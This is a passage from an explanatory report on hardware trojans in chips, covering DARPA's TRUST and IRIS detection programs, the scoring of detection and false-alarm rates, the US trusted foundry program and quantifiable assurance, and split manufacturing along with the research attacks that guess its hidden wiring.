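A processor is much harder to verify. Hicks and colleagues calculate that even a modest one, with 16 registers, small caches and 300 pins, has at least 2^655,872 possible states. A proof doesn't have to check each state separately, but it does need a specification that covers them all. The published instruction set is only part of that specification, because it describes the results a program should get and leaves most of the internal workings to the designer.

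Some of the gaps are deliberate. The specification for SPARC, the instruction set that Leon3 uses, gives designers some freedom over how memory behaves when several processors share it, so they can make faster chips. Hicks and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this freedom to hide a trojan's effects, because it's hard to test which result is correct. Licensed blocks come with even less detail, and a neural network has no comparable specification.

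Closing every gap would require a specification about as detailed as the design itself. Writing it would take a great deal of work, and engineers would have to revise it whenever the design changed. They would also have to check that nobody had written the trojan's behaviour into it, because the proof would then confirm that behaviour as intended.

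## What DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs tried to measure

A buyer who can't prove that a chip is clean can still ask how often an inspection finds a trojan and how often it raises a false alarm. Many published detection rates come from researchers who planted the trojans themselves. DARPA's TRUST program, which began in 2007, had separate teams plant the trojans, search for them and score the results. A later program, IRIS, tried to determine what a chip does without using its layout.

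### A warning based on one briefing

TRUST grew out of the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, was worried because advanced chip factories were moving abroad and the Defense Department's share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1% or 2%. It mainly advised the department to secure factories it could trust, since testing and reverse engineering "cannot be relied upon to detect undesired alterations" in finished chips.

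For this claim the Board cited a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies. Goodall thought it unlikely that anyone could verify a foreign-made chip without destroying it. In his view, testing it with signals was probably a problem with no known fast solution, and an image would have to show individual transistors through the package and the upper layers. He also asked how the cost would compare with building a small factory. These are good reasons for doubt, but his slide included no detection rates, so the Board relied on an expert's judgement rather than a trial.

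The Board recommended an annual competition to estimate how well the defences worked. It also wanted the government to keep its detection abilities secret, because an attacker who knew them could design around them.

DARPA asked for proposals in March 2007, received 29 and awarded the first contracts in October, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. Dean Collins, a deputy director at the agency, wanted to give the people who buy chips for weapons a number for how far to trust each chip, to weigh against its cost and availability. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), he said companies could already take a chip apart and report exactly what was in it, but that this could take six months.

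### Three tasks and a separate team to plant the changes

In each of TRUST's three tasks, inspectors started with something they trusted and, after a step where an attacker might have changed it, compared the result with the original.

- **Design.** Inspectors compared trusted source code with the netlist that untrusted software produced from it, or a trusted specification with a block from an outside vendor. The second comparison runs into the "if and only if" problem, since a specification seldom rules out every extra function.
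- **Manufacture.** Inspectors compared a chip from an untrusted foundry with its layout. They could strip the layers from only one chip, and the chips had nine or more layers.
- **Reprogrammable chips.** Inspectors compared a trusted netlist with the configuration file that an engineer loads into an FPGA. DARPA noted that nobody could check such a file without the chip vendor's own secret software. It wanted independent ways to confirm that the file contained the specified functions and nothing else, that it had loaded correctly, and that nobody had changed it later.

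The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) made the test articles, which are chips or design files with known, planted changes. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which devised the changes, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked out how to score the results. The defence company Raytheon and several smaller firms searched for the changes.

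This arrangement was better than that of most academic studies because the searchers couldn't adjust the trojans to suit their methods. It was also expensive. Defense Industry Daily lists a $13 million contract for the test articles, for which USC was the only bidder, and three Raytheon contracts worth about $33 million in total.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a qualifying round began in January 2008, when three contractors each received four identical copies of a chip with unspecified malicious circuitry. As in the later FANCI competition, the contractors presumably knew there was something to find. None of the teams would speak to the magazine on the record.

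### Looking for any change

Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, assumed that the attacker was a country with a modern chip industry and plenty of time. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), of the Johns Hopkins team, therefore assumed in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* that the attacker could change a chip, and asked only whether an inspector would notice. They also refused to rely on a supplier's past record, since an attacker might leave many designs alone and wait for one worth the risk.

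The program counted any unexpected change as a detection, whether or not it looked like a trojan. Inspectors therefore don't have to guess what a few extra gates are for or whether someone meant harm. But foundries also make harmless changes, such as adding unused pieces of metal and cutting holes in wide wires so that each layer polishes evenly. The comparison software has to ignore these changes, and an attacker may be able to hide a trojan among them.

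TRUST scored each inspection by two rates:

probability of detection = changed transistors flagged / all changed transistors

probability of false alarm = unchanged transistors flagged / all unchanged transistors

Collins illustrated the detection and false-alarm rates with a chip of a million transistors, two of which an attacker had altered inside a circuit that adds numbers. A method that flags one of the two and four unaltered transistors has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4 in a million. An ordinary test might show only that the adder gives wrong answers, which flags all 2,048 of its transistors. The detection rate is then 100%, but the false-alarm rate is about 2 in 1,000, twice what TRUST allowed even in its first year. The scoring therefore favours methods that locate a change, although a buyer might be satisfied to know that the chip is faulty.

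Counting transistors also gives large trojans more weight than small ones. Suppose the test articles contain one trojan of 1,000 transistors and another of 10. An inspector who finds all of the first and none of the second has detected 99% of the changed transistors but missed one of the two trojans. Missing the A2 trojan, which adds two cells, would hardly affect such a score.

Wilt and colleagues calculated how much testing it takes to verify the rates. To show with 90% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of changed transistors, inspectors have to find 21 of 21 changed transistors, or 913 of 1,000. To show that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000, they have to test 2,302 unchanged transistors without a false alarm. A single chip has more than enough transistors for this, but a method that gives one verdict for the whole chip, as power fingerprinting usually does, would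 need about 2,300 clean chips.

Combining methods helps less if they tend to miss the same changes. Two methods that each detect 80% of changes would together detect 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same changes.

### The targets

Tatum's (2015) master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, gives figures for all three of the program's one-year phases. The last row of the table follows from the other rows.

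| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed transistors detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Unchanged transistors flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Transistors in the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed, for people and machines | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |
| False flags on a clean chip | 100 | 100 | 50 |

These figures are almost certainly targets, although Tatum calls them the results of a test on an adder. The first column matches the design-task goals that Wilt and colleagues published in March 2008, during the first phase. (For the other two tasks, the first-year detection goal was 90%.) The adder seems to come from the example Collins presented seven months before DARPA awarded the contracts.

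To meet the targets, an inspector would have to examine about 200 transistors an hour in the first phase and more than 400,000 an hour in the third. A clean chip could still have 50 false flags in the third phase, because the number of transistors per chip rose almost as fast as the allowed false-alarm rate fell. If one flag were enough to reject a chip, the buyer would reject almost every clean one.

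An inspector could ignore isolated flags and look for clusters, since the parts of a trojan are usually connected, but this would make very small trojans easier to miss. Collins listed the relation between transistor and whole-chip error rates as one of the program's unsolved technical challenges.

### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

Even with known error rates for whole chips, a buyer can't tell what an alarm means without some idea of how common trojans are. If *p* is the share of chips that contain one, the chance that a flagged chip is really altered is

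p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1 chip in 10,000 contains a trojan and a test detects 99% of trojans. In a million chips, 100 would contain trojans, and the test would flag 99 of them. The number of clean chips it flags depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Altered chips flagged | Clean chips flagged | Chance that a flagged chip is altered |
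|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 is wrong about 99 of every 100 chips it flags. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only one more altered chip to the 99 false alarms. Defense Industry Daily quotes estimates that an F-35 fighter contains several hundred to more than a thousand chips. Testing 1,000 clean chips for one aircraft would produce about ten false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each of them.

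A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a chip contains a trojan from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000. The test misses one altered chip and passes about 990,000 clean ones. This estimate assumes that attackers build trojans like the ones in the test articles. If an attacker knows the method and builds a trojan that the test can't detect, a pass is almost no evidence that the chip is free of that trojan.

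The share of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows the real share. The same calculation applies to a scanner that searches AI models for backdoors.

### Scores that DARPA did not publish

DARPA made each phase depend on "go/no-go" targets, and Raytheon received contracts for all three phases. This suggests that the agency was satisfied with the company's progress, but it doesn't show which targets Raytheon met. DARPA's program page, *TRUST*, describes the two rates and the three phases but gives no results, and the contract announcements contain no scores. The public therefore can't tell whether any team reached 99%, how many test articles it examined or which planted changes it missed. Secrecy would fit the Board's advice, although DARPA hasn't given this as its reason.

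The program measured success by probabilities, and even its final targets allowed inspectors to miss 1 changed transistor in 100. It therefore couldn't provide a guarantee, although IEEE Spectrum wrote in 2008 that the findings could give the military "a guaranteed method" of telling whether someone had compromised its chips.

Tatum looked for weaknesses in the approach by comparing the netlist of a planned circuit with one extracted from its layout. He found that the comparison missed unwanted capacitance, the small amounts of charge that neighbouring wires store, and didn't effectively check for errors in the wires between gates. A netlist records which gates a wire connects, so a wire thinned to wear out early could pass. His circuits had only a few gates, and he ran the comparisons in standard commercial software. The thesis is therefore good evidence about netlist matching but weak evidence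 about TRUST's work on images of finished chips, where the shape of a wire is visible.

### IRIS: finding a chip's function without its layout

TRUST's foundry task required a layout, which the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip doesn't have. DARPA invited proposals for IRIS, short for Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits, in September 2010. According to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2011), IRIS aimed to derive a chip's function to determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it, and to estimate how long the chip would last.

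According to DARPA's *IRIS*, inspectors were to examine a chip without destroying it and with only a limited specification. They would use advanced imaging to recognise the transistors and software to work out how these were connected. DARPA describes the second step as NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as the problem grows. If a circuit has ten gates with two inputs each, and each input comes from one of the other nine gates, there are 9^20 ways to connect them, or about 12 billion billion. Images and measurements can rule out most of these. NP-completeness also describes the hardest cases, so it doesn't prove that any particular chip is beyond analysis.

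Even a complete reconstruction would not solve the "if and only if" problem, because a limited specification often doesn't define which functions belong in the chip. The method therefore could not justify the word "unambiguously."

The other half of IRIS was about reliability, which has the same sampling problem as trojans. If 29 chips all last their intended lifetime, this rules out, with 95% confidence, only that 10% or more of the batch will fail early. DARPA wanted to learn more from a small sample by using what engineers know about how chips age. For example, heat and voltage gradually change the point at which a transistor switches, and insulating layers eventually break down. Measuring early signs of aging in a few chips could show how long they will last. But the result applies to the rest of the batch only if the foundry made all of the chips the same way, an assumption a selective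 attacker would violate.

### A microscope and a design fault

The USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI) also made the test articles for IRIS, some as physical chips and others as design files. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) says that ISI planned about ten designs over three years. A second notice in SAM Daily (2011) puts the award at $14,944,522, close to the total of the two payments that Defense Industry Daily lists, $6.6 million in 2011 and $8.4 million in 2012. ISI says that its IRIS work also produced techniques for detecting counterfeit FPGAs and discovering what hidden design blocks do.

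The clearest public result is a scanning optical microscope developed under IRIS. It moves a very narrow infrared laser beam across a chip to reveal how the chip is built and what its transistors do. In September 2014, DARPA (2014) announced that a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, now had the microscope. The laboratory planned to use it for forensic work, including on chips that police had seized.

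In December, DARPA (2014) described an investigation in which the Navy laboratory, the Air Force Research Laboratory and ISI had developed a non-destructive technique for analysing and repairing chips that behaved erratically. Diálogo Américas, which reprinted the announcement, adds that they identified the exact design fault responsible. This is evidence that the tools can trace a problem to its source. But the chips were already misbehaving, so the investigators had symptoms to follow, and a dormant trojan produces none. The fault was also in the design, so the case doesn't show that anyone could detect a change made by a foundry.

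IRIS continued for several more years. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* records a grant of $264,184 for work from April 2016 to May 2018. DARPA's page now describes the program as complete and again gives no detection rates.

The two programs gave the government a way to score inspectors, a set of test articles that the inspectors hadn't designed, and at least one working instrument. Nothing published from them shows that inspection could replace control over who makes a chip, and the government didn't treat it as a replacement. Shortly before the 2017 fiscal year, a National Academies volume reported that there was no alternative to the Department of Defense's trusted foundry model and that better ways of evaluating chips had yet to be developed. In its 2018 budget, the department was still paying to improve verification for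 when a trusted foundry wasn't available, and it expected its laboratories to need more staff and equipment to keep up.

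## Trusted foundries: relying on who made the chip

Inspection can't show that a chip is free of trojans, so a buyer may prefer to control who makes it. The US Defense Department does this for some of its custom chips through the Trusted Foundry program. The government has checked the suppliers' staff, premises and procedures, and the suppliers keep a record of everyone who handles the design and the chips.

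The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) runs the program. According to the agency's page, *Trusted Supplier Program*, a trusted source must document the chain of custody, prevent tampering, guard against supply interruptions, and stop outsiders from studying or copying the design. The last two would matter to a military buyer even if no foundry had ever inserted a trojan, so the program's existence is not evidence that officials have found one.

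### From one IBM contract to a list of suppliers

In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to obtain trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the NSA started a trusted foundry program in 2004, with IBM as the only foundry. Mak (2015) explained in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, that no other US-based company could make the advanced chips the government needed in a trusted setting.

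The Defense Science Board's 2005 report, which doubted that inspection would work, also criticised how the department bought chips. The Board found that officials had "no overall vision" of what they would need and dealt with supply problems as they came up. It urged them to plan for the loss of each supplier before it became an emergency.

A second Board report, in 2006, was more optimistic. It predicted that for another 10 to 20 years, American factories would be able to meet military needs if supplies from East Asia stopped. But the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that the US share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 16% in 2007 to 10% in 2022, and that its share for the most advanced chips, those below 10 nm, was zero. A 10% share may be enough for the military, which buys 1% or 2% of the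 world's chips, but only if the factories can make the kind it wants.

In 2006 the department began accrediting other companies, mostly for older technology. By August 2014 the list had grown to 64 suppliers, including IBM. Only 15 of the others could make chips, and none of those matched IBM's most advanced processes. Industry officials told Mak's team that customers had made little use of them.

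Two months later, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. IBM completed the transfer in July 2015. Mak testified that the department had no near-term alternative, because its strategy had covered malicious changes and information leaks but not the risk of relying on a single source. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker complained that the department had not produced a strategy for secure chips until 2009, six years after Wolfowitz asked for one.

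The sale exposed a general weakness of relying on a chip's maker. A government can check a company thoroughly and still have no say in whether it stays in the business. The department kept using the same factories under their new owner. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes the latest agreement as the third consecutive ten-year contract with the same foundry business.

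### What accreditation requires

In conference slides about the program, Chesebrough (2024) lists the main requirements. A supplier needs security clearances for its premises and staff, a quality control system, a system for controlling changes to files and processes, and a plan for tracking everything it handles. In earlier slides, Chesebrough also says that suppliers log people and materials, keep the materials within sight, and document how they dispose of them.

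These rules make several of the attacks on a finished layout harder. An attacker can no longer swap cells in the file just by intercepting it on its way to an ordinary customer portal. An employee who opens the file leaves a record, and a good change-control system should reveal any difference between the version used for the masks and the one the customer sent.

Category 1A is the strictest level of accreditation. Sandia National Laboratories received it for a process that makes radiation-resistant chips with 350 nm features. GlobalFoundries offers Category 1A as its highest level of protection, above handling under export-control rules and its own commercial security measures. A customer who wants the strictest protection therefore has to order it specifically, not just buy from an accredited company.

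DMEA separately accredits design, mask making, fabrication, packaging, testing and brokering, which means arranging the work. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists GlobalFoundries' plant in Essex Junction, Vermont, for masks and fabrication but not for design or packaging. It lists two General Dynamics sites for design and brokering, and a Californian company for packaging and testing. A chip made entirely by accredited suppliers could thus pass through three companies, and the records must have no gaps when one company hands the work to the next.

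The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer for this reason. The name also causes disagreement, because some critics use it to mean only the contract with GlobalFoundries, while the program's defenders use it to mean the whole list of suppliers.

### A customer too small for a modern factory

An advanced factory can cost several billion dollars a year to run, on top of the cost of building it, according to Mak. The Defense Department can't fill such a factory with orders because it needs small numbers of many different chips, often for weapons that stay in service for decades. Commercial manufacturers want large orders and soon move on to the next generation.

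Design is just as hard to pay for. According to the National Academies, developing one advanced chip can cost up to a billion dollars. At that price, design adds $100,000 to each chip in a run of 10,000 and $10,000 to each in a run of 100,000, but only $10 for a phone maker that sells 100 million. The program arranges for several customers to share the cost of masks by putting their designs on one wafer, but each still has to pay for its own design.

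Accreditation adds to these costs. A company has to change how it works to meet the department's rules, and the department often buys too little to make this worthwhile. The National Academies counted about 80 accredited facilities but only 16 lines that make chips, many of them the sole source of what they produce. They also reported that leading chip companies don't seek military business and sometimes avoid it.

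DMEA also has its own small foundry. Between January 2014 and July 2019, it spent $32.4 million maintaining this foundry and supplied five batches of wafers from it, or about $6.5 million per batch. That might still be a reasonable price if the chips keep an important old weapon working.

Accredited factories have also fallen behind commercial ones. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the one advanced foundry the government used could make nothing finer than 32 nm. The National Academies gave the program's limit at about that time as 90 nm, which is hard to reconcile with Merritt's figure. The department later accredited a 12 nm line at GlobalFoundries, which no longer competes to make the most advanced chips. In 2024 that line was still the most advanced in the program, while the industry's best processes had reached 3 nm, and customers had only limited access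 to it.

Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* quotes an industry and government working group that feared this gap could leave the military with worse chips than its opponents. The National Academies committee wrote that as long as foreign companies lead the industry, the department can't get a chip that is both from a trusted source and among the most advanced.

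The Air Force wanted a custom chip for a jam-resistant version of GPS. According to the National Academies, engineers designed it quickly, but officials then spent years on the paperwork to justify using a US factory. Neither of the two possible suppliers was making the world's most advanced chips at the time.

Only about 2% of the Defense Department's chips come through the trusted supply chain. The National Academies took this figure from a 2021 news article, so it is only a rough guide. It also understates the program's importance, because the custom chips the program covers often do secret or specialised work. But if the figure is roughly right, about 98% of military chips would need other defences even if the program worked perfectly.

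### What accreditation leaves open

The rule behind the program applies to custom chips, but off-the-shelf parts make up most of the electronics in the military's mission-critical systems, according to a participant at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). The buyer usually has no say in where the manufacturer makes these parts.

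Participants also worried about embedded systems, small computers that outside suppliers build into larger equipment. The suppliers rarely hand over design documents because they regard them as their property. As a result, the department didn't know who made the parts that did some of the most critical jobs, such as generating random numbers. The trojan that Becker and colleagues designed for Intel's random-number generator shows how much damage a change to such a part could do.

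A trojan can also enter through a block that the designer licenses. An accredited foundry will manufacture the block with the trojan in it, and every custody record will be correct. Accrediting the designer helps only if the designer can tell whether a block contains a trojan. That requires the same methods used on untrusted designs, which are limited by false alarms and missing specifications.

Accreditation can also fail to stop a cleared employee. A clearance is a judgement based largely on a person's past conduct, and it can be wrong. An employee who makes late corrections to layouts, the step that Perez and Pagliarini exploited, has a legitimate reason to open the file. The logs may help identify the culprit later, but only if someone notices the malicious change.

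Clearances still exclude some people who would be easy to bribe or blackmail, and monitoring makes sabotage riskier for those who remain. But nobody can measure the benefit, because the absence of reported trojans is weak evidence that none exist.

### Replacing clearances with evidence

In May 2020, the senior official responsible for modernising the Department of Defense's technology said that the trusted foundry approach to buying custom chips had failed, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). The official wanted to buy from commercial factories and rely on evidence about the chips, an approach the department calls quantifiable assurance.

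Manufacturers already collect large amounts of data to keep quality high. Under quantifiable assurance, independent checkers would use such data to judge whether anyone had tampered with a chip. The main attraction, according to an expert review published by the Department of the Air Force in 2023, is that a commercial factory could make the chips in large volumes without classified premises or cleared staff, although it would still have to obey export-control law.

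The approach grew out of "zero trust", the network security principle that no person or component should be trusted by default. NDIA, a US defence industry association, supported the principle in a 2021 paper but wanted the department to prove the techniques worked before writing them into its purchasing rules.

The amount of evidence required would depend on what the chip does. *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (Schneier, 2022) quotes guidance that sets the level of assurance by how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and by how much the system depends on the part. A chip that steers a missile would need more evidence than one that runs the missile's test equipment.

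The department has tried the idea in pilot projects. In one, RAMP-C, Boeing and Northrop Grumman developed test chips using Intel's advanced 18A process. This shows that defence companies can work with a commercial foundry's ordinary tools, but not that the accompanying data would expose a trojan. Showing that would require test articles like those in DARPA's TRUST program.

In the 2023 review, a panel of 27 experts advised the department to spend more on quantifiable assurance and less on the trusted foundry (Breaking Defense, 2023). It reasoned that such assurance could partly address the riskiest stages, including design, packaging and programming, while the trusted foundry partly addressed the least risky ones. However, Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) shows that the panel used "trusted foundry" to mean the secure service at GlobalFoundries.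 Its advice is therefore a weaker argument against accrediting designers and packagers.

The panel also found that the newer approach had no roadmap. MeriTalk reported that the department hadn't settled which data it needed, how long the work would take or what it would cost. The panel wanted to keep both methods, partly because a factory without cleared staff can't handle classified designs, however good its data.

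Defenders of the existing program also argue that it guarantees supply. The contracts give the military access to a factory even for tiny orders, and for longer than a commercial product would stay on the market. Data about a chip's quality doesn't help a buyer get chips that the supplier has stopped making.

The department wanted proof that quantifiable assurance protected chips at least as well as the trusted model before it would plan a full transition. That proof may be impossible to provide, because a test can measure how often inspectors find planted trojans, but a security clearance has no detection rate to compare with it. A fairer comparison would test both methods against the same planted attacks, including one by a cleared employee.

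Quality data may also be insufficient for a technical reason. The data can show whether the production line ran normally, but it would run normally after the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues describe, so the measurements could look perfect. The checkers would also have to compare the layout and masks with the customer's original file. If the foundry itself were the attacker, they would need a way to confirm that its data were genuine, too.

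Progress has been slow. Congress told the department to set security standards for its chip suppliers by January 2021 and to apply them to purchases from January 2023. In May 2022 the Inspector General found the transition behind schedule and blamed staffing problems, the pandemic and the departure of key people. According to the National Academies, the department was three years late by 2024.

### The position in 2026

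In March 2026, DMEA's page still cited Instruction 5200.44, which requires military programs to use an accredited supplier for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. The official verdict of 2020 therefore hasn't ended the accreditation program. The National Academies had recommended rewriting the instruction to allow evidence-based assurance.

Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, describes new guidance from the department on what to do when a supplier isn't accredited. The guidance considers attacks at every stage from the first requirements to testing, including attacks through design software and licensed circuit blocks. This suggests that officials now regard evidence as an addition to accreditation rather than a replacement. However, Rambus would benefit from wider demand for such protection, so its summary is not a reliable guide to what the guidance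 requires.

The list of accredited factories has grown a little. GlobalFoundries now has trusted sites in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, according to the company's *From Fab to the Field*. In October 2024, the American chip company onsemi received Category 1A accreditation for its factory in East Fishkill, New York.

Much more money has gone into commercial factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to expand chip production in the United States, according to a 2026 GAO report. By 2024, TSMC was building in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, and Intel was preparing its own advanced process. A factory in the United States is easier to visit and is subject to American law, but it isn't automatically accredited. The National Academies warned that the department's rules would make it hard to use the newest subsidised plants. TSMC and Samsung are also foreign companies.

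Support for research has been less steady. Another 2026 GAO report found that the Commerce Department cancelled the award for a national chip research centre in 2025 and cancelled or paused awards for advanced packaging. Packaging is one of the stages the 2023 panel considered riskiest.

Outsiders can't fully judge whether the government's current mix of methods is sensible. The Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022) urged the department to adopt a single strategy for chips, but its findings and recommendations are classified. The public part lists the briefings the board's members received, including one from IBM on maintaining a chain of custody through design and fabrication.

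Commercial companies have begun to sell a version of this. FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity* (2026), a promotional article, describes an Intel service that offers customers a record of custody and restricts production to certain countries. The record could help a buyer who worries about a particular foundry or country.

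## Split manufacturing and other ways to rely less on the foundry

Officials have checked accredited foundries, but these foundries don't make the most advanced chips. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to use an advanced foundry without trusting it. They can hide part of the design from the foundry, leave no room on the chip for it to add anything, or check the chip's outputs while the chip runs.

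### Two factories for one chip

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and up to about a dozen layers of wiring above them. The transistors and the lowest wires need the most advanced equipment. The upper wires are much wider, so an older factory can make them. Split manufacturing uses this difference:

1. The designer finishes the layout and divides it at one of the wiring layers.
2. An advanced, untrusted foundry receives only the lower part, and makes wafers with the transistors and the lowest wiring.
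3. A trusted foundry receives these wafers and builds the rest of the wiring on top.
4. The trusted side tests the finished chips.

Suppose someone at the first foundry wants to override a processor's privilege check. If they had the whole layout, they could reconstruct the netlist and trace the signal that grants access. But they have only the lower part, where they see many similar gates whose connections break off at that part's top layer. They can still add a trojan, but they don't know where to attach it.

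The choice of layer is a compromise. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) lists the pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, for each of the ten wiring layers in a 45 nm process. The table is based on that list.

| Trusted foundry starts above | Finest pitch it has to make | Wiring layers the untrusted foundry sees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 140 nm | 1 of 10 |
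| Layer 4 | 280 nm | 4 of 10 |
| Layer 6 | 800 nm | 6 of 10 |
| Layer 8 | 1,600 nm | 8 of 10 |

Splitting the design at a low metal layer hides the most wiring from the untrusted foundry, but the trusted foundry then needs equipment nearly as good, which defeats much of the purpose.

### The Trusted Integrated Chips program

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a program to develop the idea. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a briefing for possible bidders, set the goal of "near 100% assurance" that chips contained no malicious circuitry. The untrusted foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and the trusted one would use one to eight. According to the solicitation in SAM Daily, the goal also included protecting designs from theft.

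Polla expected that malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered". The claim about power is doubtful for ordinary chips. Standard cells in the same row usually share power lines in the lowest wiring, so a cell that the first foundry added to a row would receive power too. Polla also described a safer option, in which the first foundry makes a uniform grid of transistors and the trusted foundry turns it into a particular circuit. The first foundry would learn nothing about the design from the grid, and the grid would be easier to inspect, but the resulting chip would be noticeably worse.

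IARPA planned to start with 130 nm chips and work towards 22 nm. The best public account of its progress is a conference update reported in Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). Six organisations had designed circuits that shared a wafer. GlobalFoundries made the transistors, IBM's factory in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring, and each team then added its own layer on top. For example, Raytheon added an image sensor and Stanford added a new type of memory. The program was moving to 65 nm and expected to reach 28 nm in 2014.

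This suggests that two companies could share the production of one chip, at least with older technology. An abstract on SemiWiki also reports successful measurements from split 130 nm test chips. But neither source describes a test in which someone at the first foundry tried to plant a trojan, and IARPA's summary of the program gives goals but no results. Both factories also ended up under one owner when IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries, and splitting a chip gives no protection from an owner who can see both parts.

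NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) concluded that split manufacturing would not be a practical alternative to trusted foundries in the near future. Each new pair of foundries in effect creates a new manufacturing process, which engineers have to develop and qualify. The masks have to line up, the materials have to bond and withstand heat together, and the companies have to share some of their most closely guarded information. Customers also want ready-made circuit blocks already proven in production, and few would exist for an unusual combination of foundries. The industry was spending an estimated $500 million a year on such blocks for TSMC's processes alone.

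NDIA saw more promise in dividing a design among several complete chips and joining them at a trusted facility. Each foundry would then follow its normal process. The drawbacks are extra development work, slower connections between the chips, and new places for an attacker to intercept signals. Any chip from an untrusted foundry could still contain a trojan, although the foundry would know less about the system it was attacking.

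### Guessing the missing wires

Split manufacturing works only if the first foundry can't work out the missing connections, but Rajendran and colleagues showed that the lower part of a layout reveals a lot about them. Layout software puts connected parts close together because short wires are faster, so an attacker can guess that each loose end connects to the nearest suitable one.

An attacker can easily rule out some guesses without measuring any distances. An input has to connect to an output, and a connection that would make a signal loop back on itself is probably wrong. A signal also normally enters each block of the circuit only once and branches inside it. According to Rajendran and colleagues, this last rule cuts the number of ways to make *N* missing connections from 2^(*N*²) to *N*!, which for ten connections is from about 10^30 to 3.6 million.

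In their smallest example, one of the chip's input ports is 1 unit from the loose end it belongs to, and the next candidate is 1.41 units away. The attacker picks the nearer one and is right. The researchers repeated this on nine standard test circuits, each divided into two blocks, with these average results:

| | Missing connections guessed correctly | Output bits that were wrong in the reconstructed circuit |
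|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layout | 96% | About 10% |
| Layout with swapped pins | 87% | 42% |

The second row shows the proposed defence. The designer swaps the positions of some connection points so that the nearest candidate is the wrong one. The method selects swaps that corrupt as many outputs as possible, with a target of 50% wrong bits, because an attacker could invert the bits if all of them were wrong. Most circuits needed fewer than 20 swaps.

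Rajendran and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by the wrong outputs it causes in a copied circuit, because a few bad connections can ruin the copy. This makes sense if the attacker wants to steal the design, but someone planting a trojan needs only the few connections that lead to the target, not a working copy. If an attack depended on three hidden connections and the errors were independent, an attacker who was right about each connection 87% of the time would have a 66% chance of getting all three. Without the defence, that probability would be 88%. A designer could strengthen the defence by swapping the pins of security-critical circuits first, but would have to know which circuits an attacker would want.

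The test circuits were small, with a few thousand gates at most, and were laid out in separate blocks. Layout software often places all of a large chip's cells together instead, which gives an attacker different clues. However, Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues report in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* that a stronger attack published in 2016, which considers the missing connections together, left most earlier schemes "highly vulnerable".

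### Counting the gates that could be the target

A defence that beats one guessing method may fail against the next, so it helps to have a definition of security that doesn't depend on the method. Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues proposed one in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013). They assume that the attacker already has the complete netlist, perhaps from a leak, and only has to find the target gate in the partial layout. A gate in the netlist is *k*-secure if at least *k* gates in the layout could correspond to it. A circuit's score is that of its least protected gate.

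Suppose a circuit has three identical AND gates (A, B and C), an inverter and an OR gate. A feeds the inverter, and B and C feed the OR gate. The attacker wants to attach a trojan to A. The designer can move wires up into the trusted layers, where the first foundry can't see them.

| Wires moved up | What the first foundry sees | Gates that could be A |
|---|---|---|
| None | One AND gate joined to the inverter, two to the OR gate | 1 |
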